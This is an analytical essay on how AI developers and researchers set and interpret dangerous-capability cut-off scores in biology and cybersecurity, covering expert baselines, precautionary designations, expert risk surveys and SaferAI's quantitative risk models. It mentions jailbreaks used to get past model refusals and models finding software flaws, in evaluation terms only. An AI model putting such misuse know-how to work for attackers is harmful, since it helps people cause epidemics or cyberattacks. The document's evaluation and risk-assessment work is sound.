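Question format can greatly change a baseline. Experts score 79% on ProtocolQA when they choose from a list of answers. When OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require written answers, even the 80th-percentile scientist scored only 54%. The two groups of experts differed, but the 25-point drop is probably mostly due to the format. A developer who compared a model's multiple-choice score with the open-ended baseline would warn of danger much too early, and the opposite mistake would delay the warning.

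The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has an even harsher format. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently, with the same chance of being right, these scores would correspond to judging 74% and 85% of statements correctly, respectively. The model would still be clearly ahead, but by a margin that might matter less to someone asking for advice in a laboratory.

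The choice of percentile can also affect when models are forecast to reach a cut-off. The average virologist scored 22.1% on VCT and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% as an estimate of the 80th. Moving the cut-off from 22.1% to 31% raises it by 0.46 in log-odds. The best VCT score rose by only about 0.39 between o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Models had passed both figures by then, but at this pace, a similar choice for a cut-off they had not yet reached could move the forecast date by more than a year.

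Percentiles estimated from small groups of experts are imprecise. OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 people. If they were a random sample of qualified scientists, there would be about a 91% chance that the true 80th percentile lies between the sixth-best and best scores, a range that could easily cover many points. The WMDP biology baseline of 60.5% comes from only two experts.

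Who counts as an expert also varies. Shanghai AI Lab describes the BioLP-bench experts as having at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on experience. OpenAI's ProtocolQA group had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work. The VCT virologists answered questions in their own sub-fields, so their average is harder to match than if each had taken the whole test.

Time and resources also differ. The virologists could use the internet, while the two WMDP experts had up to a week but no outside help. Some other parts of LAB-Bench, the source of ProtocolQA, assume that the test-taker can search databases. Shanghai AI Lab ran its models on these parts without tools, and none scored above 34% on the database questions, against 75% for experts. The lab advises caution, since the gap may reflect the missing tools more than the models' knowledge of biology. A short time limit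 would similarly lower the human score, especially for troubleshooting, where a scientist would normally look things up and try things out.

### Expert scores and novice success

Even a perfectly measured expert baseline would not show whether a model that matches it could help a novice. A model might also help a novice without matching experts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a procedure can go wrong at six points, and a novice gets past each one 30% of the time. The novice's chance of getting past all six is 0.07%. Advice that raises the rate at each point to 60% would raise that chance to 4.7%, which is 64 times as high. The advice would still be well short of expert level, since an expert who gets past each point 79% of the time would finish in 24% of attempts.

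Suppose that a model gives the right advice 79% of the time, as an expert would, but that the novice both describes the problem properly and carries out the advice correctly only 40% of the time. The novice then gets past each point 32% of the time, hardly better than alone. An exam question contains a clear account of what went wrong, written by someone who already knows the answer. A novice would first have to notice the failure and work out which details matter.

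Some evidence supports this second case. Every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested beat the 60.5% expert baseline on the WMDP biology questions. Even Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model that anyone can download, scored 73.5%, and it is implausible that this model could replace a weapons biologist. The laboratory also cites earlier studies in which models gave no significant uplift over the internet alone, although GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly.

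An expert baseline may still be the best comparison available when nobody has run a trial, because a model that scores far below experts on easy questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. But a novice baseline would often be more useful for supporting an inability claim. A model that does no better than the people it is supposed to help probably has little to teach them. If it scores above novices, it could be useful to them even though it falls below the expert baseline.

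### The case for the Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the biology testing of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They consider VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Its questions test practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses, and the question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. LAB-Bench covers published information about biology in general. ProtocolQA's designers inserted errors into public protocols, but a real attacker could download the correct versions. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the test's designers wanted to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models rather than measure practical skill.

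VCT also left room for higher scores. Anthropic had called it saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4 because the model exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since no model had scored above 43.8% and the question writers were unlikely to have got half the answers wrong. Later scores support their view. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed VCT, tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and measured 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. In July, SecureBio's best result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 53.5%. OpenAI's own figure of 55.5% comes from a set of 350 SecureBio questions, while SecureBio uses 322.

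OpenAI may be making a similar mistake with TroubleshootingBench. Sol scored only 48% on it, slightly lower than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests saturation and noise as the reason. Scores can saturate that low if many of the test's answers are wrong or unclear. Otherwise, the result suggests that Sol is no better than GPT-5.5 at these tasks.

Ho and Berg also see limits to VCT, whose questions are so specialised that even experts may not agree on the answers. Like other written tests, VCT can't measure the manual skill gained from experiments, or an attacker's ability to get hold of a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. Still, they are wary of inferring uplift from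 any question set.

VCT leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. SecureBio has built separate tests for basic laboratory methods, human pathogens of particular concern and very rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took them except one specialist, who had answered only two questions. Refusals make it difficult to compare models on these tests. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, but those may not be typical.

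According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience. The High threshold, however, concerns novices.

### After a model passes the rule-out score

Ho and Berg describe low scores on these tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and high scores as highly ambiguous. To see why, suppose evaluators give a model a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass a certain test, but so would 80% of harmless ones. Failing the test would rule out the danger, but passing would raise its probability only from 20% to 24%. On a test that every recent model passes, such as the WMDP biology questions, a pass wouldn't change the probability at all.

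*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers declare their rule-out and rule-in scores before testing. In its worked example, the rule-out score is 60%, the average for undergraduates in science and engineering. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and calls for further tests. The example has no rule-in score, which seems right for a multiple-choice exam.

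Anthropic's system cards have followed much the same logic. Its earlier models stayed below the levels at which it could no longer rule out serious help with weapons, and Claude 3 Opus did not reach even the most cautious of them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran ten biology evaluations, including an uplift trial with its own cut-off. It concluded that it could no longer rule out such help as clearly as before, but not that the model could provide it. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so OpenAI's seven figures are an improvement.

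Once models pass a test easily, developers usually replace it with a harder one, and any old cut score no longer applies. OpenAI's original capture-the-flag challenges are mostly saturated. Its current set has 63 challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, and Sol already scores 96.7% on it. Choosing challenges this way ensures that they were hard for an earlier model, but doesn't show that solving them is any closer to breaking into a defended company than solving the original ones was.

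OpenAI took a better approach when it ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-5.6. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, and let it search for flaws for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control over some programs, but never produced a complete working exploit of critical severity. This task is close to the definition of Critical itself, so evaluators don't need to convert a percentage into a level of danger. They still need some judgment, because the definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, also found that Sol could discover serious unknown flaws in widely used products.

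OpenAI applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they scored lower than Sol on its proxy tests. This is a sensible use of a proxy because it assumes only that a lower-scoring model is no more dangerous, so OpenAI doesn't have to know where the cut score lies.

### Precautionary designations

Most of the designations that triggered stronger safeguards were made because developers could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it had designed for models that give significant help with weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg). It cited the model's improving knowledge and capabilities in the area, and no single score determined the decision. Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, though they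 don't consider the tests strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop weapons.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Shanghai AI Lab cites both decisions as signs that the risks are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution rather than because a score had proved the capability.

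OpenAI used scores most visibly in July 2026, when it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both areas, the first time it had done so for the smaller models in a family. In biology, it cited the three passes out of four. In cybersecurity, it reported that all three models exceeded its High threshold on the capture-the-flag set, and it treated Sol's work on real software as further evidence of High capability.

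OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. It eventually said that the model had reached that level, not just that it could no longer rule this out. But it cited what the model could do rather than a test score.

When a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached one capability level, it usually claims instead that the model falls short of the next. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 at High but below Critical, and in September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. The new claim still needs a cut-off score, and there is less evidence for setting one at the higher level. OpenAI's Critical cut-off scores in biology rest on expert opinion about tasks that models have only recently begun to attempt.

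A precautionary designation marks the date when a developer could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which may be well before models become dangerous. Correct forecasts of the next designation and the next real danger can therefore differ by years. Better tests could also delay a designation, without any change in the models, by letting developers rule out the capability in models with higher scores.

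### Numbers and judgment

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, has criticised developers for leaving their thresholds vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds. Companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. None states how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

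Stelling and colleagues found one clear exception in OpenAI's framework, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI could express this as a number because it can observe its own rate of progress, whereas no company can safely observe how often novices succeed in making a pathogen.

They also found that 10 of the 12 companies hardly monitor risk factors outside their models, such as attackers' skills or the falling cost of getting dangerous capabilities out of a model. Changes in these factors can move the true cut score.

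The study covers what companies have written in their frameworks, so the figures in OpenAI's system cards don't count. It also scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. A company could gain points by adopting an arbitrary number. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.)

Developers can reply that tests this weak call for holistic judgment, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses. The GPT-5.6 results support this. A rule that flagged only models that passed every biology test would have cleared all three models because they failed ProtocolQA, while a rule that flagged any model that passed one test would have flagged all three on the virology questions alone. Shanghai AI Lab similarly wants cybersecurity professionals to make the final decision on its red line for cyberattacks.

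The reply is a convincing argument against a single fixed score, but not against stating in advance how the evidence will count. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether a company has applied its threshold consistently or moved it to suit a release, and they can't forecast when a model will reach it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this beforehand, and what they expect of models in the near future. A company could do all of this and still use judgment. For biology, it could commit to treating a model as High if the model passes three of the four tests, and explain any exception.

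## Expert surveys that attach a risk to a score

Developers give no estimate of how much harm a model at their cut scores would add. In 2025, two research groups asked experts for such estimates. One linked a result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to an annual risk of an epidemic, and the other linked the hardest Cybench challenge a model can solve to a criminal group's chance of success.

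### An epidemic risk for a virology score

In July 2025, Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and the generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. All of them estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI models had shown a particular capability in the first quarter of 2026.

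The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five virologist teams on VCT. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

An epidemic of that size kills at least 100,000 people, so a rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A developer or government could compare this with its hazard threshold if it had set one in the same terms. But the survey gives the risk at only one VCT result. If someone considered a doubling of the risk, to 0.6%, unacceptable, the cut score would probably be below the best team's score, but the survey doesn't show how far below.

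The experts thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. For a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, their median risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, removing nearly nine tenths of the added risk, if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The study's abstract gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5% for the VCT scenario, but the 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario.

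Oddly, respondents gave a higher median risk to the scenario in which a model does well on the VCT, a written virology test, than to the influenza scenario. A model that does well on the test might help novices make a virus, whereas in the influenza scenario half of them can already make one. The medians are close enough that the difference could be noise, and respondents may have worried about viruses other than influenza. Still, the higher estimate suggests that many of them took the VCT result as a sign of much more than the ability to do well on an exam.

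### A date that was wrong by years

The median respondent didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the team in April 2025. The survey had closed two months earlier, according to TIME. Models had probably also gained a second capability from the survey, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

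The forecast was wrong by more than five years. The survey fixed the cut score c in advance, so in the formula T = (c − s₀)/β, respondents must have misjudged s₀, how well models already did on the test, or β, how fast they were improving. Misjudging s₀ seems likely to account for much of the error, since the respondents didn't know that SecureBio was already testing models on VCT. A developer that had relied on their forecast would have expected an inability claim based on this result to last into the 2030s, although the claim had only a few months left.

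It is less clear what the wrong date means for the risk. The experts may have been right about the danger and wrong only about the timing, in which case the annual risk had already risen to about 1.5% by April 2025. Or they may have expected the VCT result to arrive in the 2030s along with many other advances, and so treated it as a stand-in for a far more capable AI. In that case, o3 met the condition but was not the kind of system they had in mind.

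Respondents gave the 0.3% without knowing whether a model would match the team, so it already averages over both possibilities. A forecaster who held both median views could give the match a probability of at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If this forecaster took the condition literally and learned only that a model had matched the team, they should have moved straight from 0.3% to 1.5%.

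A later survey points towards the stand-in reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, some months after o3 met the condition. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. It fell to 0.2% after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it.

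Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical results. The median respondent would put the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core laboratory tasks. The earlier experts gave a similar figure, 1.25%, if half of non-experts could synthesize influenza. The tasks differ, but the two panels seem to have roughly agreed on how dangerous capable novices would be. The later panel apparently didn't think that models at o3's level had made many novices that capable.

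This isn't decisive, because the later panel was a different group of people, and some of them may not have known about the VCT result. Anthropic and OpenAI had also strengthened their safeguards by then. The earlier experts had expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but only in combination with mandatory DNA screening, which TIME reported was still missing in July 2025.

Asking the original respondents again would help, and TIME reported that the institute planned to do so. If they now gave 1.5%, they had probably meant the score literally, and if they still gave 0.3%, they had probably meant something else by it. But their answers would show only what they believed, and the true risk could still be either figure. Waiting to see how often epidemics occur would take far too long. The chance of ten years without one is 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%, so a decade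 without an epidemic would only slightly favour the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without one to favour it by 20 to 1.

Laboratory trials with novices can distinguish the two readings much sooner, because they measure a step between the test score and the epidemic. If models that match virologists on VCT greatly improved novices' laboratory performance, the literal reading would be much more plausible. The institute could also have asked, before anyone knew the scores, what else respondents expected models to be able to do by the time they matched the team. A long list would have suggested that respondents were treating the score as a proxy for all of those capabilities.

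### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

The 1.5% is the respondents' estimate of how likely an epidemic would be in a world where a model reached the score. Such a world probably differs from the expected one in other ways too, probably including faster AI progress in general. TIME's headline, that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, instead treats the 1.5% as the effect of AI reaching the score.

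A hypothetical forecaster shows how large the difference can be. She gives fast AI progress a 10% chance. She puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 2.1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow, regardless of how models perform on VCT. She gives a model an 84% chance of matching the best team by early 2026 if progress is fast, and a 4% chance if it is slow. Her overall risk is then 0.3%. If she learns that a model has matched the team, her probability of fast progress rises to 70% and her risk rises to 1.5%. Both risks equal the survey's medians, even though she thinks the ability that VCT measures causes no epidemics.

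Her conditional probability is written P(harm | score). The causal probability is written P(harm | do(score)), where "do" means that someone changes the model's ability and nothing else. She still puts the causal probability at 0.3%.

Both can be useful. A government deciding whether to start preparing can reasonably act on the conditional forecast, because a high score is evidence that dangerous capabilities may be close. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would raise the chance of an epidemic. The link curve is also meant to give the effect of a model with a certain score, so a conditional forecast can place a cut score only if much of the added risk comes from the ability that the score measures. Even then, a developer could unintentionally weaken the connection between score and risk, for example by training a model heavily on troubleshooting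 questions, which might raise its VCT score by more than its usefulness in a laboratory.

The same problem affects the 0.4% forecast with safeguards. Legislators might be most likely to require DNA screening after a frightening incident, which would make the forecast understate how much screening helps. They might also pass such laws mainly in countries that already manage biological risks well, which would make it overstate the benefit. A survey could reduce this problem by asking respondents to estimate the risk in two scenarios that differ only in whether a company releases a model that matches the virologists or keeps it private.

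### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), came closer to such a comparison because its experts considered the same criminals with and without a model. In its scenario, a group sends tailored phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The experts estimated one step of this attack, creating and deploying working malware. They assumed that the phishing had succeeded and that the group had full access to the model's abilities, either by jailbreaking it or by having its weights.

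The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts give their own estimates, see and discuss one another's, and then revise. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and experts don't have to agree. The researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench challenges related to making malware and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had taken, from 7 minutes to 330. For each challenge, experts had 15 minutes to estimate the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its model could solve. The researchers told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated in another study. Nine of the twenty invited experts took part, and seven answered every question. The researchers dropped two of the seven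 for misunderstanding the 25% figure, leaving five complete sets of answers.

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mostly because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. The table gives the average final answer of the experts who completed every task.

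| Hardest challenge the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated challenges don't capture the many connected problems in real malware work, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

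Their disagreement changes the cut score a lot. Suppose the hazard threshold is a ten-point rise in the group's chance of success, to 35%. If we interpolate between the answers on a logarithmic time scale, Group A reaches 35% at a challenge of about 18 minutes and Group B at one of about four and a half hours, a difference of a factor of 16, or four doublings. If the hardest challenge that models can solve grew as fast as METR's time horizons, models would reach the two cut scores about 12 to 17 months apart.

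Agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it seems because the members had talked to one another, so it may be fairer to treat the results as two opinions than as five. One expert in Group B lowered their answer for the easiest challenge from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Another wrote, at the last challenge, that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether the challenge resembled a real network and less about how hard it was.

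The supplied baseline probably pulled the answers towards 25%. For the easiest challenge, every final answer in the published table was between 25.5% and 30%. Answers this close to the baseline are partly expected, since a model that can solve only easy challenges adds little. But the experts had no estimate of their own to compare with the 25%. The results are also hard to adjust if the baseline is wrong. For the hardest challenge, the five experts' average was 58%. If the true baseline were 10%, the chance with a model might be 43% if the model adds 33 points whatever the starting level, or 23% if it multiplies the chance by 2.3.

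Some experts also said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty. A random order would have reduced this effect. Giving each group a different baseline would have shown how strongly the baseline influenced the answers, though not very precisely with so few people.

Solve time is a good measure of a challenge's difficulty, but difficulty isn't the same as usefulness to an attacker. Group A's average estimate was lower for the third challenge than for the second, although the third took the fastest team nearly three times as long. One expert explained that the third was more tedious but needed less creativity. Experts also asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, how strong the company's defences were, and how long the criminals had. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making slightly different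 assumptions, so some of the disagreement may have come from interpreting the question differently.

The problem with conditional forecasts also partly affects the pilot. It holds the attacker fixed, but experts still had to guess what else a model could do if it could solve, say, Frog WAF. Several explicitly inferred broader skill from one challenge. A model that had practised mainly on capture-the-flag exercises might solve the same challenge without that skill, and its risk estimate would then be too high.

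### Cybench after the pilot

Models had solved nearly all of Cybench within a year of the pilot's publication in March 2025. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all ten trials, and Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

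The sources differ on what Opus 4.6's score means. The summary gives it as the success rate for a single attempt, while AI World describes it as success within 30 attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30, so a very unreliable attacker could still score high on the second measure. SaferAI's experts had asked about this ambiguity, which no longer matters for Mythos Preview.

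According to the pilot's curve, criminals with full access to either model should now succeed at the malware step 40–65% of the time. This estimate depends heavily on full access. If only half of such groups could get a model to cooperate and the rest stayed at 25%, a success rate of 58% with the model would bring the average to about 42%. The curve also can't separate models that both score 100%, so it can't measure any extra danger from Mythos Preview. That model reproduced 83% of the known software flaws in CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks, while Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%.

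Other tests may also saturate before anyone has worked out what their scores mean. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". An elicitation takes time to organise, so it would make sense to choose tests with tasks much harder than current models can solve, and to ask experts about those tasks too. The drawback is that experts then have to imagine models unlike any they have used, as the respondents in the epidemic survey did.

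### Better panels

SaferAI has since changed its method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. These answers distinguish an expert who is unsure from one who confidently disagrees with the rest, which the pilot's single percentages couldn't do.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate the parts of a ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate for every task. Another gave a figure that was a third of the supplied baseline, as though that expert had ignored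 it. A baseline can mislead experts who rely on it, but their answers are also hard to compare if they aren't given one or overlook it.

Recruiting more experts is expensive, and few people know both the hazard and the AI models well. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as simulated experts. Researchers could cheaply repeat an elicitation with them under many wordings and baselines to find out how much the answers depend on either. But the simulated experts' answers wouldn't be independent of one another, since the models draw on much the same training data. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on rating scenarios, in which simulated answers correlated only moderately with human ones and had a positive bias.

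Surveys can also ask generalist forecasters, though superforecasters and biosecurity experts don't always agree. Williams and the institute analysed an earlier tournament in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and found that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the experts did. In the institute's later survey, superforecasters came closer than virologists to predicting the result of the laboratory trial, although the groups were small. But predicting a trial is a different skill from judging how much a given model would help with one step of a cyberattack, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully make that judgment.

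Cyber panels can at least check their answers against real-world evidence. Anterola and colleagues point out that these panels can draw on decades of data about vulnerabilities and breaches, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. One of SaferAI's experts made such a check during the pilot, arguing that existing models could probably already solve the easiest challenge, so if that ability gave attackers substantial help, some effect should perhaps be visible in the real world.

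In biology, a laboratory trial can help narrow experts' disagreement about risk. Before one trial's results came out, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents gave annual risks between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. When they answered again three months later, the range was notably narrower. But by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the narrowing may have come from following the group.

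## Risk models that convert a score into expected harm

Experts can estimate how often an attack would succeed with a given AI model's help, but total harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each success does. A risk model combines these quantities into an estimate of expected harm. Evaluators can also use it to work backward from the harm they would tolerate to a cut score.

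### From tolerated harm to a cut score

A risk model usually treats each kind of attack as a separate pathway. For pathway j, the expected harm per year is

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. To find the harm that an AI model adds, modellers calculate this for a world with the AI model and a world without it, and sum the differences over all pathways:

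ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ] with AI − E[Hⱼ] without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises to $144 million. Either change alone would add $20 million, and the remaining $4 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

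To place a cut score, evaluators choose the increase in harm they would tolerate, solve for the success probability that would produce it, and find the score at which the link curve reaches that probability. If P is the only quantity that changes, from a baseline of p₀, a tolerated increase of τ allows a success probability of

p\* = (1 + τ) × p₀

SaferAI's Cybench pilot provides a curve for trying this. Its experts took a criminal group's chance of getting malware to work without AI to be 25%. If the chance with AI is p, and the other steps, the number of attacks and the damage per success stay the same, expected harm is p/0.25 times what it would be without AI. The table shows the p allowed under each of three tolerances. It also shows how long the fastest human team would need for the challenge at which each group of experts reached that p, interpolated from the experts' answers.

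| Tolerated rise in harm | Allowed success probability | Cut, Group A | Cut, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | About 9 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 40% | 35% | Just under 20 minutes | About 4.5 hours |
| 100% | 50% | About 3 hours | Not reached |

The pilot put early-2025 models at 30–35%. Someone who would tolerate only a 20% rise in harm should conclude that these models had reached or passed the cut score, while someone who would tolerate 40% should conclude that they had at most just reached it. The two would disagree even if they accepted every estimate in the study.

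Raising the tolerance from 20% to 40% moves each expert group's cutoff by about one doubling of solve time. At either tolerance, the two groups' cutoffs are nearly four doublings apart. In this range, resolving the experts' disagreement would do more to locate the cutoff than agreeing on a tolerance.

A tolerance in dollars also requires an estimate of the baseline harm, H₀. If D is the tolerated increase and p₀ is the baseline probability, the allowed probability is p₀ × (1 + D/H₀). Suppose p₀ is 25% and the tolerated increase is $40 million a year. If the attacks already cost $100 million a year, the allowed probability is 35%. If they cost $10 billion, it is only 25.1%, which no panel of experts could distinguish from 25%. A percentage tolerance avoids this problem because N and h cancel out, but it permits much larger losses from common attacks than from rare ones.

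### SaferAI's six steps

The pilot covered one step of one attack. In December 2025, SaferAI published a six-step method for modelling whole attacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Cyberattacks alone have 560 combinations under the categories SaferAI uses, so modellers keep the ones that are plausible, that resemble past attacks, or that AI seems likely to affect.
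2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attempt has to complete, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of AI models, such as benchmark scores, that experts can use to judge how much the quantities would change.
5. Ask experts to estimate each quantity for AI models of several levels of ability.
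6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which gives a distribution of annual harm.

In the fifth step, the experts learn the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with that model would develop a certain kind of malware. Stating the success rate settles whether "can solve" means once or consistently, which experts had asked in the pilot. The method also encourages them to infer what else such a model could do, as several did in the pilot.

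In the last step, each random draw uses one expert's answers for every quantity. If an expert expects both more attackers and more damage, those estimates stay together, so the result reflects the full disagreement between experts. Averaging each quantity across experts first would hide much of that disagreement.

SaferAI tested whether reviewers would notice bad baseline figures. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model, along with their explanations, and sent them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and he might have missed a subtler error.

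### Choosing the indicators

SaferAI looks for key risk indicators that are unsaturated, accepted by the research community and relevant to the risk. To simplify the work, it also requires a fixed scoring method, realistic self-contained tasks, and a way to rank those tasks by difficulty. These rules exclude most cyber benchmarks, many of which use multiple-choice questions or another AI model as the judge.

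SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench for its first cyber risk models. BountyBench contains 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses in their software. The AI model has to detect, exploit or patch each flaw. The fastest human team's time on each Cybench task indicates its difficulty. BountyBench has no similar measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

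An indicator can quickly stop meeting the criteria. When SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025, the best model it used for Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 55% of the tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their risk model because they considered it saturated.

### Nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments, and in the most sophisticated, a leading state conducts espionage. Others include data theft, attacks that overload a website, ransomware, and sabotage of infrastructure. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios each have a small-target and a large-target version, to show whether AI would let the same attackers take on bigger victims.

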